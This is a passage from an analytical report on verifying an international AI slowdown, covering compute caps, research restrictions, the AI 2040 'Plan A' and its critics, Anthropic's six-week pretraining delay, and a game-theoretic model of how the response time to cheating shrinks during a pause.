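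Enforcement would also become harder. Koopmanschap and Barten divide it into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of declared chips, keeping new chips under control, and finding hidden sites. They argue that inspectors could still do the first two under a much lower limit, at greater expense, because they would be watching known chips and factories. Inspectors would first lose the ability to find hidden sites, because small ones blend in.

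Eventually no cap on training compute will be low enough. A single H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 1.6 × 10^22 operations in a year. If it had enough memory, it could do a year-long training run for a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today in about nine years' time if compute requirements fall by a factor of 3 a year, four and a half years if they fall by 10, and two and a half if they fall by 60. Barnett thinks that controls on computation would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough. Lowering the cap on a schedule can keep controls useful for some years before that point, but only slower research can delay the point.

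### Restricting the research

A government that wanted to slow research would have to decide what to forbid and then check that people had stopped. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check but does not settle what to forbid.

Restricting chips would hinder only part of the research into better algorithms. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 operations, according to earlier work by Barnett that Scher cites. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in about 35 hours, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. The other half needed more, and many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one.

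People are easier to watch than small clusters, at least while research depends on them. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people matter for frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them about what they have worked on since the ban. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The commission has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. International judges could approve searches. Resident auditors could follow the work inside companies such as OpenAI, as inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. An AI system could screen the companies' code and pass on only suspected violations.

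The MIRI draft's review of training code in monitored data centers would be a further check. Someone who discovered a forbidden method on a small secret cluster would usually want a large one to exploit it, and the review would stop them from using the method at a monitored site. Such a review is one of the most valuable measures on Scher's list, though it would not cover a large site that inspectors have not found.

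Barnett and colleagues rate tracking key researchers as technically ready, but they rate monitoring research and defining what to prohibit as needing significant further work. If AI systems come to do most of the research, tracking people will matter much less, because a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a cap that would have lasted 2.7 years would last at least 27. That is too optimistic, because the people who carried on might include a government's best scientists, and a small group with good ideas can make disproportionate progress. Still, a restriction on research could make the cap last years longer, even if many people evaded the restriction.

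### What open science would lose

Restricting research forbids far more harmless activity than limiting large training runs. The methods that would help a violator also lower the cost of a medical model, cut electricity use and let universities compete with companies. AI researchers normally publish their papers and code, and outsiders find errors in them. Under several of Scher's proposals, researchers would register their plans, submit results before publication and work on monitored computers.

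Reviewers often could not tell which work was dangerous. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer was about machine translation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the design's advantage is modest in a small experiment and very large at scale, so a reviewer who saw only the small experiment would have had little reason to object. Reviewers could forbid whole fields, which would stop a great deal of useful work, or forbid only what looks dangerous, which would miss the next advance like the transformer. A secret project faces the same uncertainty, because it cannot tell in advance which of its ideas are worth a large run.

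Scher points to nuclear secrecy as a precedent, since American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists. But in 1979, after the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, others published similar material and the government dropped the case. Twenty years later a federal appeals court held that encryption code was protected speech and that the government could not require a license to publish it. The court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. An American ban on publishing training methods would face the same constitutional objection, and would affect far more people than the secrecy rules on bomb design.

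Scher also warns that governments could use these measures for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. But protecting informants threatens almost nobody's freedom, and reviewing the code of large training runs affects a small number of organizations. Lie detector tests for researchers and software that monitors their computers are much more intrusive, and the scientific evidence does not establish that lie detectors work for screening. A government worried about open science could adopt only the first two measures and accept that some forbidden research would continue.

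### Losses that governments could not reverse

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | What would have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI, including longer inference; the building of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can operate without people |
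| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; distributed training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; changes in world politics |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; the influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the pattern is plausible. Expelled inspectors can return, and a government can seize chips it failed to track if it finds them, but nobody can make a published method secret again. A lapse in research limits therefore does more lasting damage than an equally long lapse in inspections. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. That looks too pessimistic if methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, since a cap with a 500-fold margin would last for years without such limits. It is closer to right if methods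 improve by a factor of 60 a year or if the margin is small.

Governments cannot withdraw a better algorithm, but they can still offset it by reducing the number of hidden chips. The time a hidden project needs is the computation the model requires divided by the combined speed of the project's chips. If a new algorithm needs only a tenth of the computation, the warning time stays the same if the number of hidden chips also falls to a tenth.

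## A pause that lets chips accumulate: the AI 2040 proposal and its critics

A treaty could slow the improvement of algorithms while letting the number of chips keep growing. The most detailed proposal of this kind is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story by the AI Futures Project. The project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published the plan on 9 July and call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

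### The rules of Plan A

Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would decide together where new chips go, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them into declared data centers. Each side's auditors could inspect the other's sites. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one to two years to develop.

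Companies could keep training better models, up to a ceiling that both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts. Large numbers of AI systems at that level would then work, under guard, on how to make superintelligence safe.

Companies would also have to publish their training methods, and governments would ban any they considered too dangerous. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which lets a model pick up new abilities while people are using it. Tests before release would reveal little about such a model. The American and Chinese presidents argue about it and finally agree on a ban.

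Under the proposal's most unusual rule, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Chips would stop working unless the rival government kept sending them encrypted permission. If either country broke the deal, the other could disable its chips and destroy its data centers. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips out of the other's reach, so that both could return to roughly where they stood before the deal.

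### Why the project prefers more chips to better algorithms

Guards can keep chips in a building, but anyone who learns of a better algorithm can use it. A covert project with few chips therefore falls behind if the permitted AI systems improve mainly because they have more chips, but it can copy improvements that come from better algorithms.

One of the project's researchers has put rough numbers on this. With all research public, covert projects might be able to use 67% of the progress in algorithms and data, but only 10% of the progress that comes from training with more computation, because companies would guard the resulting models. If each kind accounts for half of all progress, the share that leaks is

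0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38%.

About 56% would leak if algorithms and data accounted for 80% of progress, compared with 21% if they accounted for 20%. The inputs are guesses, but they explain why the plan's drafters would rather add chips.

The same researcher estimates that strict secrecy around algorithms would also reduce the leak, from 38% to 7%. But outside scientists would learn almost nothing about whether the new models were safe, and a company could secretly build a lead. The project accepts the larger leak to avoid both problems.

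More chips can also make AI easier to supervise. Many current models reason in text that people can read. Reasoning in streams of internal numbers, which researchers call neuralese, might be more efficient but would be much harder to check. With plenty of chips, developers could keep using readable reasoning even if it were less efficient.

The project also doubts that a long, strict pause is best. The researcher who estimated the leaks puts the chance of a very good future, as a personal judgment, at 95% if governments carry out Plan A well for a full ten years, 50% if they simply impose harsh limits on computation for as long, and 20% with no slowdown. The project still considers a much stricter halt like the MIRI draft a serious alternative, and Kokotajlo has said it might be better.

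### How much could stay hidden?

Alexander reports that the project expects the two governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in huge data centers that are hard to hide, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead to the rest. Epoch AI, using mostly public information, has traced only 78% of frontier chips to an owner. Governments with legal powers should do much better, but the 98.5% figure is a forecast.

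The remaining 1.5% is a worst case, in which a cheating government gets to use every chip that nobody can find. The project's median estimate for a competent Chinese covert project is about 0.5% of world computing power. Both figures are shares of the world total, and the missing share of China's own stock could be much larger. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts China's share of world computing power before the deal at about 8% in its critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Half a percent of the world total would be about a sixteenth of China's stock, and 1.5% would be nearly a fifth if all the untraced chips were China's. Alexander concludes that the United States could be sure of auditing at least 98.5% of China's chips, but a worldwide tracing rate of 98.5% does not guarantee this.

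Even 0.5% is a lot of computing power. The project assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so a covert effort with 0.5% of them would have a million, about as many as the largest data centers have today. Running at half speed, they would pass the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 operations in about 33 minutes.

Plan A can tolerate this because the permitted projects would be far larger. Alexander says that, by the project's calculation, a covert effort would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the world's stock of chips grew a hundredfold while the hidden stock stayed at a million, the hidden share would fall from 0.5% to 0.005%. But inspectors would have to become more accurate, because a million chips diverted from declared sites would then be only one in 20,000.

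A large lead over a covert project protects against being overtaken, but it gives less protection against a model that is dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a pathogen. The absolute number of hidden chips matters for that danger, and it would be very large.

The project's researchers are not confident that the deal would hold. One estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes it or comes close enough to force the other side to respond. Another estimates a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within its first ten years. If the two risks were independent, the deal would have only a 40% chance of avoiding both. Alexander points out that the START and New START nuclear treaties together lasted only a few decades, and the Iran agreement far less.

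### What happens to the chips if the deal fails

If the agreement broke down, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed it. Forethought compares these chips to dry tinder that a city piles up while holding back a fire. The worry is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make this process about five times as fast.

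Forethought reads the plan as letting computing power grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. A breakdown in 2033 would lead to an explosion 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and a breakdown in 2040 to one about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The rule of thumb may not hold over such a range, since some experiments cannot run much faster however many chips are available. But even a much smaller acceleration would leave governments little time to respond.

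Algorithms that regulators had banned would accumulate along with the chips. Because the research is public, a government that left the deal could immediately start using all of them. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to move first if it suspected another of planning to.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Forethought points out that if an uncontrolled explosion in 2030 were almost certain to kill everyone, a faster one later could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the deal might create a new danger. The AI Futures Project accepts part of this argument. One of its researchers writes that a breakdown could easily leave the world at greater risk than if there had been no slowdown.

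### Would either country destroy the chips?

The project answers that the accumulated chips would not survive a breakdown. The researcher chose sites in Mongolia and Canada because their owners could not defend them there. The United States would destroy its data centers in Mongolia as it left, to keep China from taking them, and China would do the same in Canada. If the sites were closer to home, a government might fight to keep them, or its rival might decide that an attack was not worth the consequences.

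Forethought doubts that this would work in time. If detecting a breach took several days, the intelligence explosion might be over, or the violator might have copied its best models elsewhere. The violator could also have disabled the chips' shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend the buildings. If a third power such as Europe were involved and only China could reach its data centers, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

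Forethought worries most that the injured side would choose not to act. Suppose the United States breaks the deal in 2040, when China has 20% of the world's computing power and the United States has 35%. If China destroyed the American data centers, the United States would destroy China's, and both would fall back on their reserves. China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having about a tenth (a ratio of 8 to 80), and its economy would suffer enormous damage. It would have reason to act only if it believed that the intelligence explosion was likely to be disastrous for everyone.

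This objection is persuasive. In six years, governments failed to agree on an effective response to Iran's breaches, even though such a response would not have required them to destroy their own industry. Under Plan A, they would have only days to agree, and to stop the violator from quickly rebuilding, they would also have to destroy chip factories and the new industries that AI had made possible.

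Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically when they detected a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy without anyone deciding to do so. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique posted on LessWrong, explains why false alarms are likely. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch, but a breach of an AI agreement might be visible only to experts, who would disagree about what they were seeing.

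The critique also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disagreements, apart from presidents bargaining with and threatening each other. A member of the project replied that public research and the threat of destruction would still be better than the present situation, and welcomed suggestions for a better procedure.

### Restricting chips and letting algorithms advance

Forethought leans toward the opposite approach. Governments would ban new computing capacity and new chip factories, then let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement failed, far fewer chips would be available for a race. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post proposes a similar "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of chips. The commenter expects algorithmic progress to continue more slowly as a result, and thinks the restriction alone would often gain 15 to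 30 years.

Forethought's main argument is that starting with few chips is easier to reverse than letting them accumulate. If governments later found that they needed more chips to make AI safe, they could build them, though it would take a while. If they let chips accumulate and then found that they could not detect cheating quickly enough, they would have to demolish very expensive data centers, and the owners would resist. Forethought says it is not sure which approach is safer overall.

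The approach has serious disadvantages. Better algorithms would leak to covert projects, and those projects' share of the world's chips would stop shrinking because the declared stock would no longer grow. Developers might also have to use neuralese sooner, because less efficient models that reason in readable text would need too much compute. To limit the benefit to covert projects, Forethought suggests tighter security, algorithms that work well only in very large runs, and software designed to run badly on the chips a covert project would have. It is unknown whether anyone could do the last two reliably.

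An unexpected research breakthrough would be dangerous under either a chip ban or Plan A. One reader of Forethought's critique worries about a new kind of AI that learns from far less data, and notes that governments can count chips more easily than they can judge research. Under a chip ban, such a discovery could let a small hidden site build a dangerous model. But as another commenter on the launch post observes, a breakthrough would have a bigger effect under Plan A, because there would be many more chips to use it on.

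| | Let chips grow and slow algorithms | Restrict chips and let algorithms advance |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true about detection | Governments can spot a breach at a declared site within hours or days, and will act on it | Inspectors can keep finding hidden sites as the number of chips a dangerous model needs falls |
| What must be true about algorithms | Regulators can recognize dangerous methods and stop companies from using them | Most large advances need many chips, so a shortage slows them down |

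The evidence on algorithms is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues' work on gains that appear only in large runs supports restricting chips, while Barnett's count of innovations that needed only a few chips supports slowing research directly. Large sites are hard to hide, which favors Plan A as long as dangerous models require such sites.

The project's own probabilities give Forethought some support. The researcher who made the 20% estimate regards breakdown as the bigger risk overall, and extra chips make that risk worse. But the 20% estimate is based on permitted projects having far more chips than covert ones. Under a chip ban, the risk from covert projects would probably be higher, so comparing 50% with 20% doesn't settle the choice.

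Some people reject both approaches because they leave researchers free to publish. A commenter on the launch post wants governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as the American government has restricted military radar technology since the Second World War. Kokotajlo objects that this would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another participant adds that if the two governments shared a secret method that needed few chips, either could use it without the other knowing.

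### What lawful users would lose

Plan A would leave lawful users with much more computing than a chip ban would, but nearly all of it would be open to government monitoring. *Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that consumer services that store nothing their users type could run on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, that another 100 million could run services with weaker privacy protection, and that up to 100 billion would have no such protection. The plan would also ban more advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid the monitoring by running a newer model on their own machines.

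The critique compares this to letting the government read every file on a person's computer. The comparison is fair if, as the project expects, almost all business and politics comes to depend on AI. The project replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban and with far more private use. It also argued that surveillance would be worse if a few companies controlled the best AI. Both claims may be true, but a government that had installed monitoring equipment for a treaty could later drop the privacy rules and keep the equipment.

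### Anthropic's six-week delay

No government has tried either approach, but one leading company has delayed a large training run. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to other projects, including alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

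In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects pausing AI development but argues for slowing it. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project modeled the same delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

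If one company, Anthropic, starts one stage of building one model six weeks later, it may lose a large part of its lead, but dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later. Most of the difference between six weeks and two to three days comes from research that continues during the delay. If methods improve by a factor of 10 a year, six weeks of progress reduces the computation a model needs by about 23%. A run that would have taken four months could then finish four weeks sooner on the same chips, making up two-thirds of the delay. At a factor of 3 a year, it would still make up about two weeks.

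Developers can also keep improving the models they already have. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that further training of existing models could produce an AI as good at AI research as the best human researchers. They also warn that unused algorithms would accumulate under a limit on pretraining, so companies could catch up quickly once it ended. Limits on the computation spent on research have a similar drawback, because companies can switch the chips back to research later. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit on pretraining, since later catch-up does not necessarily cancel the time gained.

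A rule that slows the research itself does better in the same model. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, and Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. That wait is a third as long as Anthropic's training delay, but it would apply to each new model and hold up the work that leads to the next one.

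These figures measure only time, but the work Anthropic does during its delay may also be useful. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But the public can't easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. The outside evaluators who have started working inside Anthropic are better placed to find out.

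## How response time shrinks during a pause: a worked model

If an agreement lets chips accumulate, the time available to respond to cheating can shrink even while both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. Neither gains on the other during the pause. But each month, the added chips would let either country restart its research at a faster pace, so the later one starts cheating, the less time the other has to act.

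Most of the model's inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In the model, the follower is six months behind, and the pause begins when the leader has AI that fully automates software engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything.

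The six-month lag roughly matches Epoch AI's estimates. On a combined measure of ability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The lag may now be shorter. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and many of China's leading models are open-weight.

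### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader by distilling its models or by copying or stealing its methods. Own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, d, of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts with a gap of G0, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G0 + a/d) × e^(−d × t) − a/d.

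The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which happens after

T* = ln(1 + u) / d months, where u = d × G0 / a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. A six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9 and d about 13% a month. Suppose the follower's own research contributes one unit of progress a month. Diffusion at first contributes another 3.9, and the gap is about 29.5 units. At that starting speed of 4.9 units a month, the follower would close the gap in six months. But there is less to copy as the gap narrows, so the follower slows down. It takes just under four months to close the first half and more than eight to close the second:

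ln(4.9) / 0.132 ≈ 12 months.

The full model also lets research speed up as chips accumulate and AI improves. It puts d at 10.6% a month, with diffusion supplying 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured that share. Gan chose the diffusion rate to reproduce the project's one-year estimate. With a four-month lead and the same catch-up time, diffusion would have to supply 94%. If the speeds in the simple example stayed the same instead, a follower four months behind would catch up in a little under ten months.

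Better security lengthens the catch-up time because it slows diffusion. Halving the diffusion rate adds 2.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5.

### Why a fixed inspection standard fails

If the follower cheats, the leader can restart with some of its lead intact only if

detection delay + time to restart < catch-up time.

This is the timing condition with the catch-up time in place of T. The one exception is a pause that is due to end before the follower could catch up, because the leader will then restart in time even if it never notices the cheating.

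In the model, the number of chips doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of that number. After a year of pause, the follower has four times as many chips and can do its own research twice as fast. Diffusion does not speed up, so the catch-up time falls by less than half, from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months. After two years, it is 5.74 months.

Suppose the two governments had agreed that inspectors must detect cheating within a year. That is just quick enough if the cheating starts when the pause does and the leader can restart at once. If the follower began cheating in month 12 and inspectors took ten months to notice, they would have met the standard, but the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month. If the leader needed two months to restart, inspectors would have ten months to detect cheating that began on the first day, but less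 than four months if it began two years later.

Iran's breakout time also shrank as it installed centrifuges, but by then Iran was exceeding the limits of its agreement, and other governments could object. In this model, both countries are free to install the chips, so the response time runs short without either country doing anything wrong.

### What it takes to deter cheating

Whether a country would cheat depends on what it expects to gain. Gan gives each country the same payoffs:

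| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These numbers combine the value of surviving (1), the value of strategic control over the future (4), the cost of developing AI or of pausing, and the risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value. The risk is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. If both countries pause, each expects half of the control, so the payoff is

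(1 − 0.1) × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both countries therefore race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer a mutual pause, which would give them 2.5 each.

Monitoring can change this. If inspectors catch a cheating country in time, its rival restarts and both get the race payoff of 1.0. Let q be the chance of catching it in time. Cheating is no better than complying if

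q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which requires q to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

### Deterring an attempt and stopping one

At that 32%, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. In the model this does no harm, because a government that weighs the payoffs correctly has no reason to try. But a real government might misjudge the odds or want control more than its rival expected, or a military agency might start a program without its political leaders' approval.

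Prevention therefore requires much more inspection than deterrence. The model assumes that inspectors find a secret program at random, at a constant rate of m a month, so the chance of missing it for w months is e^(−m × w). With twelve months available, deterrence needs a rate of only 0.032 a month, at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a program. Holding the program's chance of success to 10% would require a rate six times as high.

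Arms control has used both standards. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) says verification is meant to detect any militarily significant violation before it jeopardizes security, which is a standard of prevention. The IAEA asks its inspectors to detect and deter forbidden activity. Its one-month detection goal for plutonium metal is too slow for prevention, but it may still deter a country that fears sanctions or war afterward. The model of an AI pause leaves out such later punishment, so a cheating country loses nothing if it is found out after its secret program has overtaken the leader.

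For irreversible harms, prevention is the goal that matters. A threat to restart a race might deter a cautious government from secretly building a dangerous model, but it would help little once a less cautious government had built one.

### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Both countries also have to be willing to pay for inspections. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each than a race. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 times the rate m, so neither would accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Deterrence needs a rate of 0.383 divided by the number of months available, where 0.383 is ln(2.2/1.5). The two requirements are compatible only if the catch-up time is at least

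0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. As the catch-up time falls, the necessary monitoring becomes more expensive:

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Payoff after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
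| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than bear the burden of the inspections needed. Even before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not certain, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

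In this example, the two countries could not reliably prevent a successful attempt even at the start. By the model's formula, if both paid for as much monitoring as they would ever accept, an attempt on the first day would still succeed about half the time.

Cooperation lasts much longer if monitoring is cheaper. At half the cost, it lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the proposed 36-month pause remains for the follower to catch up before the scheduled restart. At twice the cost, cooperation never begins. It also ends sooner if the leader takes longer to restart, in month 14.8 if the leader needs one month and in month 10.9 if it needs two. Two months would be fast for a government. The American investigation of Megaspeed, for example, has gone on for well over a year.

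An agreement can also last longer if it commits both countries to the same research on AI safety. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each country will pay more to preserve the pause, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The gain disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

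### What a cap on chips would change

The response time shrinks because chips accumulate, so limiting chips should slow the decline. Gan tests faster growth and finds that cooperation would end in month 10.9 if chips doubled every three months instead of six. For slower growth, the paper gives only the follower's initial catch-up time, which would be 13.3 months instead of 12 if its research capacity grew half as fast.

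The paper does not calculate the effect of slower chip growth, but its equations allow a rough estimate. If chip growth were half as fast, with chips doubling once a year, the catch-up time would fall to 6.89 months only around month 42, after a 36-month pause had ended. If nobody added any chips, it would stay at about 15 months throughout.

Under Plan A, as Forethought reads it, the world's computing power would double every five or six months for the first three years of the deal and about once a year after that. The early years would resemble Gan's main case, and the later years would resemble Gan's slower case. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarize the plan, describe countries capping growth at one doubling a year through tradable compute permits.

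But in the model, a cheating country's secret program grows along with its total number of chips, whereas Plan A would put nearly all chips in declared data centers that the rival can inspect. If a secret program could use only a fixed number of hidden chips, new declared chips would not speed it up, and the response time would stop shrinking, at least until the cheating country expelled the inspectors and seized the declared sites. So a pause needs to cap the number of chips a country could turn to forbidden research before anyone stopped it, which could be done by limiting the total or by guarding the declared chips well.

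A cap on chips would help much less if research into better algorithms continued. If algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year, the slow estimate, each chip would do roughly the work of three after a year, which is close to the fourfold yearly growth in chips that the model assumes. At a factor of 10 a year, a secret program would gain speed faster than in the model even if nobody installed new chips.

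### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan presents month 18.9 as the result of chosen inputs, not as a forecast. The values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and changing them moves the date a good deal. If control were worth 6 to each country instead of 4, the critical window would rise to 8.6 months under the same formulas, and cooperation would end around month 12. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would have less to gain from a pause, and cooperation would end in month 10.8.

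The speed of AI progress has little effect on the date. If the leader needed 36 months instead of 18 to build AI that surpasses experts, the date would move only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

All findings in the model are true and public, so the leader never restarts because of a false alarm. Nuclear inspectors cannot assume this, and according to Cochran, the IAEA's technical advisers listed the probability of a false alarm as one of four quantities that inspection planners have to set. Suppose that, when both countries were complying, a mistaken finding set off a race 10% of the time. Cooperation would then be worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35, and under the model's formulas it would end around month 8. This rough calculation suggests that even fairly rare false alarms could shorten an agreement by more than half.

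The leader might also cheat. The model assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond, because there is no catch-up time to calculate when the leader pulls further ahead. If the follower's response time also shrank as chips accumulated, cooperation would end in month 12.4. Cooperation would still end in month 18.9 if the leader's secret program became decisive only after it had built AI that surpasses experts.

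More evenly matched countries would have less time. A follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader would rely on its own research and catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could begin at the standard monitoring cost, though one could at half that cost. If the two countries were also equal in ability, any secret progress would immediately put the country that cheated ahead. An agreement between equals is possible only if a small lead is not worth much. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement never begins, but if it takes a twelve-month lead, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If export controls lead China to build a rival chip industry, as Nvidia's chief executive has argued, the controls could therefore make a later agreement harder to sustain.

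Deterrence also requires that the injured country would restart. In the game it would, since racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. But the game puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40%, while the paper's own simulation puts it at 80%. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather let its rival win than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the standard monitoring cost, cooperation is then possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Forethought similarly doubted whether either country would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy data centers.

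The simulated benefits of pausing depend on another strong assumption, that the first country to build AI that surpasses experts can end the danger from the other country's program. On that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country's program remains dangerous, the same pause leaves a risk of 79%, compared with 99% if the countries race.

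Being overtaken may also be the wrong thing for governments to fear. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower pulls ahead. But it then has nobody to copy, and at the same level of ability its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses experts, in month 39.6. So even undetected cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for espionage or cyberattacks.

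In the timing condition, T measures the time until irreversible harm, which is different from the time until the follower overtakes the leader or arrives first. If the danger lies in a second country having a model about as capable as one the leader already has, the catch-up time is a fair estimate of T. If the danger begins only with more capable models, the secret program needs more time to build them, and governments have longer to respond.

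How much longer depends on how capable AI is when the pause begins. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* argues that pausing at a higher level of ability leaves less time before a violator reaches a dangerous level, because existing models speed up work on their successors. Gan's model includes the same effect, and research becomes ten times as productive between the point where AI automates software engineering and the point where it surpasses experts. A pause that began before AI could do most of the research would give inspectors more time to find a secret program.
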